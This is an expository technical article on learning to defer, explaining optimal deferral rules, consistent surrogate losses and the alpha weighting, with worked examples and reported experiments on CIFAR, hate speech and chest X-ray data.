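# Learning to defer to an expert when few expert predictions are available

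## What it means to defer, and the best possible deferral rule

Learning to defer is a machine learning approach in which a system, for each input, either makes a prediction itself or passes the decision to an expert. The expert is usually a human professional, such as a doctor or a content moderator, and sometimes a larger, more expensive model. The approach suits tasks where neither the system nor the expert is better on every input. To divide the work well, the system must estimate where the expert tends to be right, and standard training methods derive this estimate from the expert's predictions on the training cases. These predictions are scarce. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes the shortage as critical and as an obstacle to using such systems in practice.

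Suppose a hospital has a model that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia and a radiologist who can read them too. For each new image, the system either reports the model's diagnosis or sends the image to the radiologist and reports hers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) give this as one of their motivating examples in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They write that neural networks can outperform radiologists at detecting pneumonia on X-rays, but that there are many obstacles to full automation and a model that does triage is an intermediate step.

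### The system and its loss

X is the input, here the image, and Y is its true label, one of K classes. The expert's prediction M is also one of the K classes. The classifier h takes an input and returns a class. The rejector r takes the same input and returns 0 to let the classifier answer or 1 to defer to the expert. It must choose from the input alone, before the expert sees the case. Training does not change the expert, who has her own strengths and weaknesses. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers, P(r(X) = 0).

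Mozannar and Sontag measure the whole arrangement with one number, the system loss. In its 0-1 form every wrong answer costs 1 and every right answer costs 0, whoever gave it:

> L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(X) ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 0} + 1{M ≠ Y} · 1{r(X) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases and any randomness in the expert's answers.

Suppose that out of 1,000 X-rays, the classifier answers 700 and gets 35 wrong, while the radiologist answers the other 300 and gets 30 wrong. Coverage is 0.7 and the system loss is 65/1,000, or 0.065. The radiologist's error rate is twice the classifier's, but this doesn't show that deferring was a mistake, because her 300 images may be the harder ones. The system loss doesn't count errors that the classifier would have made on those 300 or that the radiologist would have made on the other 700.

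Training uses triples (x, y, m), where x is an input, y is its true label and m is the expert's prediction for it. In ordinary supervised learning, a radiologist's reading often serves as the label. In learning to defer, the same reading cannot serve as both y and m, because the expert would then never be wrong and the best policy would be to defer every input. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) therefore defines m as the prediction of a fallible expert, which may differ from y. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) notes that in medicine the true label often comes from a panel of radiologists. Under the 0-1 loss, all that matters about m is whether it equals y, a yes-or-no variable called the expert correctness.

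### Rejection without an expert

Letting a classifier abstain is a much older idea than learning to defer. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimal rule for rejecting inputs and related the error rate to the rejection rate. In the cost-based version of this reject option, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and a fixed amount c for a rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the optimal rule for several classes as Chow's rule, which rejects when the probability of the most likely class is at most 1 − c and otherwise predicts that class. At c = 0.3, for instance, the classifier predicts only when that probability exceeds 0.7.

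More data does not remove the need to abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes regions where examples of different classes overlap, so the features do not determine the label. One interpretation of this overlap is that some features are missing.

The cost of rejection can be hard to specify, for example when errors and rejections are measured in different units. Selective classification doesn't need this cost and instead limits how often the classifier may abstain. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) formalise this as minimising selective risk, the expected loss on accepted cases, subject to a minimum coverage, the share of cases accepted. They also consider maximising coverage subject to a cap on selective risk. They prove that both problems and Chow's lead to the same kind of strategy,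 which predicts the best label, accepts the case if its expected loss is below a threshold, rejects it if above, and randomises at the threshold if necessary. The strategies differ only in how the threshold is set.

None of these formulations contains an expert. They either impose a fixed penalty for each rejected case or limit how many cases can be rejected, and what happens to a case afterwards has no effect on the choice. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included the next decision maker in the objective and called the result learning to defer. They made a small change to the loss, replacing the constant penalty for each case passed on with the expert's loss on that case. They also proved that rejection learning is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same constant α on every example. Adding a deferral penalty equal to the rejection penalty minus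 α then makes the two objectives identical.

Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. A reject option would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea by predicting reoffending in COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants. They simulated the expert with a second classifier that also received one extra fact, whether the defendant had reoffended violently. This expert erred on 24% of cases, against 29% for the baseline model. In another run, they made the expert less accurate overall than the model by flipping its predictions with 30% probability for defendants below the mean age. The deferring system was still more accurate than a rejecting one at each deferral rate, and at its best it beat both the expert alone and the classifier alone,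 by deferring more on older defendants. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the test was easy because the expert's reliability depended on age, which was among the model's inputs. A real judge's errors may not depend on any recorded feature.

### The optimal rule, one input at a time

If h and r may be any functions at all, the lowest possible system loss has a simple form, which Mozannar and Sontag derived by looking at each input separately. Fix an input x and write

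> p(x) = the largest of the class probabilities P(Y = y | X = x)
>
> q(x) = P(M = Y | X = x), the probability that the expert is right

If the classifier answers with class y, the chance of an error is 1 − P(Y = y | X = x). The most likely class makes this as small as possible, namely 1 − p(x), and it does so whatever the rejector does elsewhere. If the expert answers, the chance of an error is 1 − q(x). The system loss is the average, over all inputs, of whichever of the two errors the rejector selects. Since the rejector is free to choose at each x without regard to the others, the minimum comes from taking the smaller error every time:

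> defer, r(x) = 1, exactly when q(x) ≥ p(x)

When p(x) = q(x), both choices have the same expected loss, and the rule defers by convention. The rule's overall expected loss is 1 − E[max(p(X), q(X))]. No other classifier and rejector can achieve a lower loss, and this loss is never higher than that of the best classifier alone or the expert alone.

Suppose an X-ray has three possible labels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best classifier predicts the first label and is right with probability 0.6. The system should defer if the radiologist is right on such an image with probability 0.7, because that is higher than 0.6, and keep the case if she is right with probability 0.5.

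Suppose the radiologist is right 70% of the time on half of all images, say those from patients like the ones she treats daily, and 50% of the time on the other half, and that the image shows which half it belongs to. The classifier alone errs 40% of the time, and so does the radiologist alone, since (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4. The optimal rule errs 35% of the time, with a coverage of one half. Chow's rule can't achieve this for any c. The class probabilities are the same on both kinds of image, so it rejects all of them or none, and the error is 40% either way. The two rules coincide when the expert is equally reliable on every image, because q(x) is then a constant that takes the place of 1 − c.

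*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) adds a charge c for every call to the expert, so the system should defer only if the expected saving in loss is at least c. In the example the radiologist's advantage is 0.1, so a charge of 0.15 would keep even the first sort of image with the classifier. The paper's version of the rule also covers a fixed classifier that is not the best possible, by using the probability of the label that this classifier actually gives. If the classifier wrongly chooses the second class, it is right with probability 0.3, and the radiologist should get the case even when her chance of being right is only 0.5.

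### How an expert can beat the best classifier

An expert can reach a success rate of 0.7 when the most likely label has a probability of only 0.6, but only if she knows something beyond the image. Otherwise, her answer may vary, but once the image is given it carries no further information about the label, so q(x) is an average of the class probabilities, weighted by how often she names each class. That average cannot exceed the largest class probability, 0.6. She reaches 0.6 if she always names the most likely class, and 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 if she names the classes in proportion to their probabilities.

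To get to 0.7, she must know something that the model does not. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives the obvious example, in which the radiologist may have the patient's medical records while the model has only the X-ray. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are based on the image alone, and the records can add information about the label.

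We can use data to test whether real experts have such information. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues pair cases with nearly identical recorded features, swap the experts' decisions within each pair at random, and repeat this many times. If the experts used nothing beyond the recorded features, their real decisions should fit the outcomes no better than the swapped ones do. They applied the test to emergency-room decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and found strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah likewise found that algorithms often outperform people on average, but that human judgment improves predictions on particular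 cases that can be identified in advance.

An expert's extra information justifies deferral only if it outweighs her errors, because deferring hands her the whole decision. A radiologist who has the records but reads images carelessly might be right half the time on the example image. The optimal rule would not defer to her, even though some way of combining her opinion with the model's might do better than either alone.

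All this applies to the best possible classifier. A trained classifier falls short of it because data are finite and because its hypothesis class, the set of functions training can choose from, may not contain the best function. So even an expert who has no information beyond the classifier's input can be the better choice on some inputs.

### Two ways to train, two kinds of data

The optimal rule uses probabilities that nobody knows, so a system has to learn its decisions from examples. Charusaie and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. Joint learning looks for the pair of classifier and rejector with the lowest system loss. Staged learning first picks the classifier with the fewest errors over all cases, as if there were no expert, then holds it fixed and looks for the rejector with the lowest system loss. The second stage can also start from a classifier that somebody else trained,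 and Soen and colleagues stress that this is useful when retraining a large model would be too expensive.

If the classifier and rejector can be any functions, training them jointly or separately gives the same optimum, because the best classifier predicts the most likely class whatever the rejector does. The choice matters when the hypothesis class is too small to get every region right. In practice, the 0-1 loss is hard to optimise directly, so joint learning also needs a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag provided one with the same optimal decisions.

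Joint and staged learning differ in the data they can use. Charusaie and colleagues assume an annotated set of triples (x, y, m) and an unannotated set of pairs (x, y). The unannotated cases have true labels y but lack the expert's prediction m. Joint learning in its plain form needs m for every case, so it cannot use the unannotated set. Staged learning can train the classifier on the unannotated set and keep the annotated set for the rejector. Hemmer and colleagues divide the data in the same way, with far fewer annotated cases than unannotated ones, and fill in the missing expert predictions with a model's guesses.

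A small annotated set mainly hurts the estimate of q(x), because any case with a true label helps to estimate p(x), but only the triples help to estimate q(x). Suppose the radiologist is right with probability 0.7 on images like the one in the example, and the annotated set contains 20 such images. By chance alone, she will get 11 or fewer right about 11% of the time. The estimate of q(x) then falls below 0.6, and the system wrongly keeps the case.

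### Why expert predictions are scarce

The most obvious reason for having few expert predictions is that they are expensive to collect. Data sets have grown to millions of examples, and Mozannar and Sontag consider it more realistic to expect an expert to label only a fraction of a data set. In medicine, each prediction also takes a highly trained specialist's time.

Staff also change. Madras and colleagues thought it unnecessary to collect decisions from one specific person because people's judgments show common trends, so a system trained on some decision makers might carry over to others. Hemmer and colleagues hold that knowledge and biases differ between individuals, so every new expert must supply their own predictions. If they are right, a hospital with frequent turnover has to keep collecting new predictions. Even one person's record can go out of date within hours. Mou and colleagues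 cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

Existing labels are of little help, because the people who made them are seldom the people who will receive the deferred cases. A label may be a majority vote of crowd workers, a panel's decision or a laboratory test result. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, has more than 224,000 images from 65,240 patients, with labels extracted automatically from radiology reports. Three radiologists agreed on the labels for a further 200 patients, and eight labelled a test set of 500. Mozannar and Sontag still had to simulate the expert in their experiments on CheXpert.

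## A consistent loss for learning to defer

The optimal rule specifies when to defer, but a system still has to learn a classifier and a rejector from data. The direct approach is to search for the pair with the fewest system errors on the annotated training cases. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, cannot do this search because it lowers the loss by changing the network's parameters in small steps. A small step usually changes no decision, so the 0-1 loss stays the same until a decision flips and the loss jumps.

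Even for very simple models, no efficient search method is likely to always find a good classifier and rejector. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied tasks with two labels where the classifier and the rejector each split the inputs with a flat boundary. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can be relied on to find a pair with an error rate even slightly below one half, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. Without an expert, linear programming efficiently finds an error-free linear classifier whenever one exists.

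The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, learning the overlap of two half-spaces. In the construction, the expert always answers 0, the classifier answers 1 inside the first half-space, and the rejector defers to the expert everywhere outside the second. The system then answers 1 exactly on the overlap, so an efficient method for learning to defer would also solve the hard problem.

Models are usually trained with a surrogate loss, which is smooth and, ideally, convex (bowl-shaped, so that it has no false minima). A surrogate is useful only if lowering it also leads to good decisions. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) define a surrogate as consistent if any sequence of models that brings the expected surrogate loss down to its lowest value over all functions also brings the system loss down to its lowest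 value. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of models, so a particular network trained on a particular data set may still do badly.

Consistent surrogates for the reject option already existed for two classes. They used one function for the classifier and another for the rejector, but later work showed that this design could not be consistent for more than two classes. Mozannar and Sontag solved the multiclass problem with a different design.

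### Deferral as an extra class

Their model outputs K + 1 scores, a score g_i(x) for each class i and a score g_⊥(x) for deferral. The system defers if the deferral score is at least as high as every class score, and otherwise predicts the class with the highest score. Adapting an existing network requires adding one output unit and replacing the loss.

Deferral is one of K + 1 actions, and each action has a cost. Naming a class costs 0 if it is the true label and 1 otherwise. Deferring costs 0 if the expert is right on this case and 1 if she is wrong. The average cost of the chosen actions equals the system loss. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost is a standard problem called cost-sensitive learning, so a consistent surrogate for that problem is also consistent for deferral.

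Mozannar and Sontag built one by generalising cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. First, the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

> s_i(x) = exp(g_i(x)) / [exp(g_1(x)) + … + exp(g_K(x)) + exp(g_⊥(x))]

Each action then gets a weight equal to the highest cost on that case minus the action's own cost:

> loss = − Σ_i (highest cost − cost of i) · log s_i(x)

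The sum runs over all K + 1 actions. At least one class is always wrong, so the highest cost is 1. The true label therefore has weight 1, the wrong classes have weight 0, and deferral has weight 1 if the expert is right and 0 if she is wrong. This leaves two terms:

> L_CE = − log s_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log s_⊥(x)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy for the true label y. The second is the cross-entropy for deferral, and it is included only when the expert is right. Suppose the network assigns shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three X-ray labels and 0.2 to deferral, and the first label is true. If the radiologist was wrong, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69, and training moves share from everything else, including deferral, to the first label. If she was right, the loss is 0.69 − log 0.2 = 2.30. In that case, the loss is lowest when the true label and deferral each have a share of one half,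 which makes sense because predicting the label and deferring would both have been correct.

The loss is convex in the scores, because cross-entropy is convex and the weights are never negative. With logarithms to base 2, it is also never smaller than the 0-1 loss. When the classifier answers wrongly, or the system defers and the expert is wrong, the chosen option (another class or deferral) has at least as large a share as the true label. The true label's share is then at most one half, so the first term is at least 1. With natural logarithms, the bound holds up to a constant factor and the minimiser is the same.

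### Deriving the minimiser

With no restriction on the functions, the scores at one input don't constrain those at another, so we can minimise the expected loss separately at each x. Write η_i for P(Y = i | X = x) and q for the probability that the expert is right on x. Averaging the loss over the possible labels and expert predictions gives

> − η_1 log s_1 − … − η_K log s_K − q log s_⊥

The last weight is q because the second term counts only when M = Y, which happens with probability q. The class probabilities add up to 1, so all the weights add up to 1 + q.

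Raising the score g_i raises log s_i by 1 − s_i per unit and lowers the logarithm of every other share by s_i per unit. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to g_i is therefore

> (1 + q) · s_i − η_i

and for the deferral score it is (1 + q) · s_⊥ − q. The expected loss is convex, so it is lowest where all these derivatives are zero:

> s_i = η_i / (1 + q) for each class i
>
> s_⊥ = q / (1 + q)

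All the shares have the same denominator, so we only need to compare the numerators. The classifier picks the class with the largest η_i, and the system defers exactly when q is at least as large as that probability. This is the optimal rule, so the loss is consistent.

In the running example, the labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the radiologist is right with probability 0.7. Dividing by 1.7 gives shares of about 0.353, 0.176 and 0.059 for the labels and 0.412 for deferral, so the system defers. If she is right with probability 0.5, the divisor is 1.5, the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.067 and 0.333, and the system predicts the first label. The shares rank the actions correctly, but they are not the probabilities that the actions are correct. For example, the first label's share is 0.353 in the first case, although its probability is 0.6.

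The derivation also shows why this loss depends heavily on the expert's predictions. Without m, we cannot tell whether to include the second term, and leaving it out would treat the expert as wrong. If the radiologist had labelled only a random tenth of the images, the average weight on deferral in the example would fall from 0.7 to 0.07, and the system would keep a case it should defer.

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so it also matters how quickly the system loss falls as the surrogate falls. Charusaie and colleagues proved that, with K classes and no cost above 1, if the expected surrogate is within ε of its minimum, the system loss is within √(16Kε) of its minimum. With three classes, this guarantees a system loss within 0.05 of the minimum only if ε is about 0.00005 or less. A later bound does not grow with the number of classes. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in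 *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, give its constant as √(2(J + 1)) for J experts. With one expert, the gap is at most 2√ε, so an ε of about 0.0006 is enough to guarantee the same 0.05. In both bounds, halving the guaranteed gap requires cutting ε to a quarter.

### The weight alpha

When the expert is right on a case, the classifier doesn't need to be. A small model might do better to spend its capacity elsewhere. Mozannar and Sontag therefore added a parameter α that changes how much such cases count towards fitting the true label:

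> L_α = − (α · 1{m = y} + 1{m ≠ y}) · log s_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log s_⊥(x)

At α = 1, this is the original loss. With a smaller α, training gives less weight to fitting the labels that the expert gets right, and the system defers more readily.

Mozannar and Sontag note that the loss is not consistent for any other value of α. The same derivation shows why. Let a_i be the probability that the expert is right on this input when the true label is i. The weight on class i is no longer η_i. It becomes

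> η_i · (1 − (1 − α) · a_i)

while the weight on deferral is still q. Suppose the radiologist is right 55% of the time whichever label is true. With α = 0, the first label's weight is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. The system compares 0.27 with 0.55 and defers, although the classifier would be right 60% of the time. More data would not correct this, because it is what the loss prefers at its minimum. Even an image whose label is certain would go to her, since 1 × 0.45 is still less than 0.55.

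Values of α above 1 cause the opposite mistake. With α = 2 and a radiologist who is right 70% of the time, the first label's weight is 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02, so the system keeps a case she would handle better.

The classifier can also choose a label that isn't the most probable. Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the expert is right 40% of the time when the first label is true and never otherwise. At α = 0, the labels get weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and deferral gets 0.2. The system therefore predicts the second label and is right 40% of the time, while predicting the first would make it right 50% of the time.

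Mozannar and Sontag nevertheless recommend tuning α, because real models are limited. Retraining from scratch for every value would take a lot of computation, so they suggest splitting the training data, for instance 80 to 20. They train a first model on the larger part, with α = 1 or ordinary cross-entropy, then fine-tune it on the smaller part for each candidate α between 0 and 10. They use a validation set to choose which version to keep and how far the deferral score must exceed the best class score before the system defers. Adjusting this threshold can undo some of the bias towards or away from deferral, but every step of the tuning uses more expert predictions.

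### The mixture-of-experts loss

Madras and colleagues had earlier trained deferral systems with a loss that looks closer to the system loss. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which a gate divides cases between several predictors. Here one of the predictors is the human, whom training cannot change. Mozannar and Sontag analysed a version for several classes. Let ρ be the probability of deferral that the rejector assigns to x, and let t_y be the classifier's share for the true label among the K classes only:

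> L_mix = − (1 − ρ) · log t_y(x) + ρ · 1{m ≠ y}

The two parts are on different scales because the classifier's part is a logarithm and can be arbitrarily large, while the expert's part is at most 1. The best classifier shares are the class probabilities, whatever ρ is. The classifier's expected part is then (1 − ρ) times the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The expert's expected part is ρ times her error rate, 1 − q. The expected loss is therefore smallest at ρ = 0 if the entropy is smaller than 1 − q, and at ρ = 1 otherwise.

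For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms. The rejector would defer to a radiologist who is right half the time, since the radiologist's error rate of 0.5 is less than 0.90. It would defer to anybody who is right more than about 10% of the time. The entropy is never smaller than the classifier's error rate, 1 − p, so at the loss's ideal minimum the rejector can err only by deferring too often. The loss satisfies realizable consistency, a different guarantee that concerns restricted hypothesis classes, but it is not convex in the classifier and rejector together.

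When Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it failed in the opposite way and learned never to defer. They used a slightly different version of the loss above, in which the expert's penalty is also logarithmic. It is almost zero when she is right and log 10, about 2.3, when she is wrong. Like Madras and colleagues, they stopped the rejector's gradient from reaching the classifier. Madras and colleagues had done this to keep the classifier accurate on its own, but it also keeps the classifier from adapting to the expert.

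After 200 passes through the training images, the network fitted them perfectly. The classifier's training loss was close to zero everywhere, while the expert's was still 2.3 on her errors, so never deferring looked best. Mozannar and Sontag take this as a sign that consistency is crucial. That seems too strong, since the inconsistency should cause too much deferral and overfitting explains the result. Their own loss avoids the problem because deferral still has a share of one half on every case that the expert got right, even when the network fits the training data perfectly.

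### Other consistent losses

Cross-entropy isn't essential to the construction. Charusaie and colleagues proved that any consistent loss for ordinary classification with K + 1 classes can take its place. If ℓ(i, g) is the loss when i is the correct class, the surrogate is

> Σ_i (highest cost − cost of i) · ℓ(i, g(x))

The expected weights, divided by their sum, form a probability distribution over the K + 1 actions, and the action with the lowest expected cost has the highest probability. A loss that identifies the most probable class therefore identifies the best action. Squared error is one such loss, and at its minimum the outputs in the running example are again 0.353, 0.176, 0.059 and 0.412.

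Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, arrived at the same kind of loss from a rewriting of the system loss. If the expert is wrong on a case, the system errs whenever its action is anything other than the true label. If she is right, its loss is

> 1{action ≠ y} + 1{action ≠ defer} − 1

If the system predicts the true label or defers, one of the two indicators is 0 and the other is 1, so adding the constant −1 gives a total of 0. If it predicts a wrong class, both indicators are 1 and the total is 1. Replacing each indicator with a cross-entropy term and dropping the constant gives Mozannar and Sontag's loss.

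Verma and Nalisnick proposed another consistent loss in 2022, which splits the task into K + 1 separate yes-or-no problems. The deferral output is trained on one of these, predicting whether the expert is right. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) write out this loss alongside Mozannar and Sontag's.

A consistent loss can still be hard to train with, for example when each call to the expert adds a penalty c. If the expert is wrong, deferring has a penalty of 1 + c, the highest on the case. This gives the true label a weight of 1 + c, but it also gives every wrong class a weight of c. With 100 classes and c = 0.1, the wrong classes have a combined weight of 9.9, against 1.1 for the true label. The true label still has the largest single weight, but only a tenth of the total. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, report that earlier work traced poorly fitted classifiers to this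 effect and proposed two remedies, one applied after training and one during it.

Liu and colleagues found that a related problem arises with several experts, even without a charge. Each expert adds her chance of being right to the denominator of the minimiser. The denominator is at most 2 with one expert, but it is 6.6 with eight who are each right 70% of the time, which shrinks the shares of the first two labels in the running example to 0.091 and 0.045. Their order is still correct, but a trained network has a much smaller difference to detect. When Montreuil and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 system simulated experts with overlapping skills, system accuracy under the cross-entropy loss fell from 81.5% with 8 experts to 71.2% with 32. A classifier without any expert scored about 91%.

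Montreuil and colleagues propose to separate the two estimates. One softmax covers only the classes, and a separate output for each expert estimates how likely she is to be right:

> loss = − log t_y(x) + λ · (average log loss of the expert outputs)

The positive constant λ sets the balance between the parts. At the minimum, the outputs equal the class probabilities and the experts' probabilities of being right, with no shared denominator. System accuracy in the same test was about 92% for 8, 16 and 32 experts. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10 images with real people's labels, where accuracy was 96.2%, against about 95.6% for the cross-entropy loss. The separation also helps when expert predictions are scarce, because only the second part contains m, so a case with no expert prediction can still help to train the classifier.

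### Experiments with a fully annotated training set

Mozannar and Sontag tested their loss on four data sets where every training case had a prediction from a simulated expert. They used real annotators' labels only in a separate test, CIFAR10H, with few expert predictions. The main baseline was a staged method proposed by Raghu and colleagues in 2019, which Mozannar and Sontag call Confidence. It trains one network to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert is right, then defers if the second network's confidence is higher. Both methods are consistent, so the comparison tests whether training one network for both purposes works better in practice, not whether consistency helps.

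**CIFAR-10.** The data set has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. The expert was perfect on the first k classes and guessed uniformly at random on the others. The classifier was a 28-layer network that Mozannar and Sontag deliberately handicapped by training it without data augmentation, and it reached 90.47% accuracy alone. Another baseline trained the rejector only to recognise the first k classes. System accuracy, in per cent, was as follows for five of the ten experts:

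| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone (expected) | 19 | 37 | 55 | 73 | 91 |
| New loss, α = 1 | 90.41 | 91.47 | 93.40 | 96.49 | 97.70 |
| New loss, α = 0.5 | 90.92 | 91.94 | 93.66 | 97.11 | 99.00 |
| Confidence | 90.47 | 90.71 | 92.52 | 95.50 | 98.05 |
| Rejector trained on the expert's classes | 89.54 | 89.48 | 90.64 | 95.28 | 98.16 |
| Mixture of experts | 90.40 | 90.40 | 90.40 | 90.40 | 95.09 |

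Averaged over all ten experts, the consistent version with α = 1 beat Confidence by 0.45 points, but it was slightly behind at k = 1, 8 and 9. The version with α = 0.5 beat Confidence by about one point on average and was ahead for every k up to 9. These accuracies have no measure of spread, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The mixture-of-experts figure for k = 9 comes from the middle of training, because by the end that system had stopped deferring there too.

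This expert suits the inconsistent version, which helps explain why it won. On an image that clearly belongs to one of her classes, a well-trained classifier and the expert are both almost certain, so with α = 1 the class and deferral have nearly equal weight. With α = 0.5 the class has about half the weight of deferral, so the case goes to the expert, who never errs there, whereas the real network sometimes does. On the other classes she is right only a tenth of the time, and the smaller α hardly changes the comparison. The smaller α would do more harm with an expert who is right 55% of the time on every image.

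At k = 5, the system with α = 1 answered 71.35% of the cases itself and was right on 95.42% of them. Confidence answered about as many, 72.12%, but was right on only 92.45% of them. So the gain came from a better choice of which cases to defer rather than from more deferral. Mozannar and Sontag also found a larger lead with small training sets.

**CIFAR-100.** The network alone reached 79.28% accuracy, this time with data augmentation. The expert was right with probability 0.94 on the first k of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. With α = 1, the system beat Confidence by an average of 1.60 points for k between 30 and 90. The gap was widest at k = 70, where the system scored 87.58% and Confidence scored 85.15%.

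Part of this gain came from using the expert more. At k = 70, the new system deferred 38% of the cases and Confidence deferred 20%. At k = 10, both systems had lower accuracy (78.67% and 78.48%) than the classifier without any expert. The new system deferred about 11% of the cases at k = 10, and the expert was right on fewer than half of them. A learned rejector can do worse than the classifier alone if it misjudges the expert, although the optimal rule never can.

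**Hate speech.** The third data set contains 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The simulated moderator's reliability could depend on whether a language model classified the tweet as African-American English. One version gave the correct label with probability 0.9 for both groups of tweets and otherwise guessed. In two other versions, this probability was 0.75 for one of the groups.

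The methods had similar accuracy. With the even-handed moderator, the new loss reached 93.36% and Confidence 93.22%, while a system that knew the moderator's true reliability reached 93.57%. When she was less reliable on African-American English, the figures were 92.91%, 92.42% and 93.22%, in the same order. When she was less reliable on the other tweets, Confidence did slightly better than the new loss, with 90.60% against 90.42%.

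Both ways of combining the classifier with the even-handed moderator were less fair than either alone. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. This difference in false positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.031 for the moderator, but 0.45 when Confidence combined them and 0.294 with the new loss. This can happen because the rejector may send the moderator the tweets that the classifier would wrongly flag from one group, but leave those from the other group with the classifier.

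A system could also be fairer with a less even-handed moderator. With the moderator who was less reliable on the other tweets, the difference was 0.15 for Confidence and 0.231 for the new loss. The system loss counts errors regardless of whom they affect, so nothing in the training prevents such effects.

**CheXpert.** Mozannar and Sontag trained a separate deferral system for each of five chest X-ray findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They made the simulated radiologist more reliable on patients whose X-rays showed support devices, on the idea that she might know their medical history. Her chance of being right was 0.7 to 1 on these patients and 0.5 or 0.7 on the others.

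Since radiologists' time is limited, the researchers made the comparison at every level of coverage. They ranked the test images by how far the deferral score exceeded the best class score, then deferred the highest-ranked ones, as many as the coverage allowed. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the system ranks a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it.

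With a radiologist who was always right on patients with devices and 70% right on the others, the new method's best area exceeded that of Confidence by 0.019 to 0.042, depending on the finding. The lead was at most 0.010 when she was 70% right on all patients. This fits the theory, since there is less to learn about an expert who is equally reliable on all patients. The lead averaged over all levels of coverage shows no such clear pattern. For an enlarged heart, it was 0.024 with the equally reliable radiologist and 0.027 with the one who was better on patients with devices.

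The new method also had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers chose α separately for each finding to maximise the combined system's area on validation data. They calibrated the baselines on the same data but gave them no comparable setting to tune. Some of the lead may therefore come from setting α to values for which the consistency proof does not hold.

In a further test, they hid the left part of every X-ray from the model during training and testing, so that no amount of data could make the classifier perfect. All the methods did much worse, but the gap between them remained. In each of these tests, however, the expert's reliability depended on something visible in the input: support devices in an X-ray, the class in a CIFAR image, or the dialect in a tweet. The system also had her prediction for every training case, so it could learn where she was reliable.

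## When the model class is too small

Consistency guarantees assume the loss is minimised over all functions. A real system searches a limited hypothesis class, such as straight-line boundaries or networks of a fixed size, and the best rule may lie outside it. Scarce expert predictions make this more likely. Mozannar and colleagues argue that the cost of collecting them favours small classes, such as a linear layer on top of a pretrained network. A classifier from a small class can't get everything right, so it matters whether the expert can make up for its errors.

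### A classifier that should ignore most of the cases

Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two labels and two groups of cases, where a straight line separates the groups. In the smaller group, a different straight line separates the labels about as well as anything can. In the larger group, no line does, because part of it needs a complicated curve and in another part the inputs don't contain enough information to tell the labels apart. The expert labels the whole larger group correctly because she knows the curve and has information the model lacks.

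Suppose the classifier and the rejector can each draw only one line. The best arrangement fits the classifier to the smaller group and uses the rejector's line to send the larger group to the expert, and no system, however complex, could do better. Staged learning misses this arrangement because it first fits the classifier to make the fewest errors over all cases. Most cases are in the larger group, whose classes no line can separate, so the classifier's line is likely to fit neither group well. The rejector then has no good option for the smaller group.

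Mozannar and Sontag simulated a similar situation 200 times. Each trial had 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases from two groups with ten-dimensional, normally distributed inputs. The group sizes, means and variances were random. The expert followed the best rule for one group, and all the models were linear. With the weight α set to 0, their loss gave an average system accuracy 6.39 points higher than the staged method Confidence (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) and 2.01 points higher than the mixture-of-experts loss (0.14 to 4.06). It did about as well as a method that was given each case's group, with a difference of 0.22 points (−1.71 to 2.15).

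The consistent setting, α = 1, only matched Confidence. With this setting, the classifier's line is still fitted to the labels of cases the expert gets right, so it is again a compromise between those cases and the ones the expert gets wrong. At α = 0, the cases the expert gets right no longer affect the fit to the labels, so the line can be fitted to the expert's errors.
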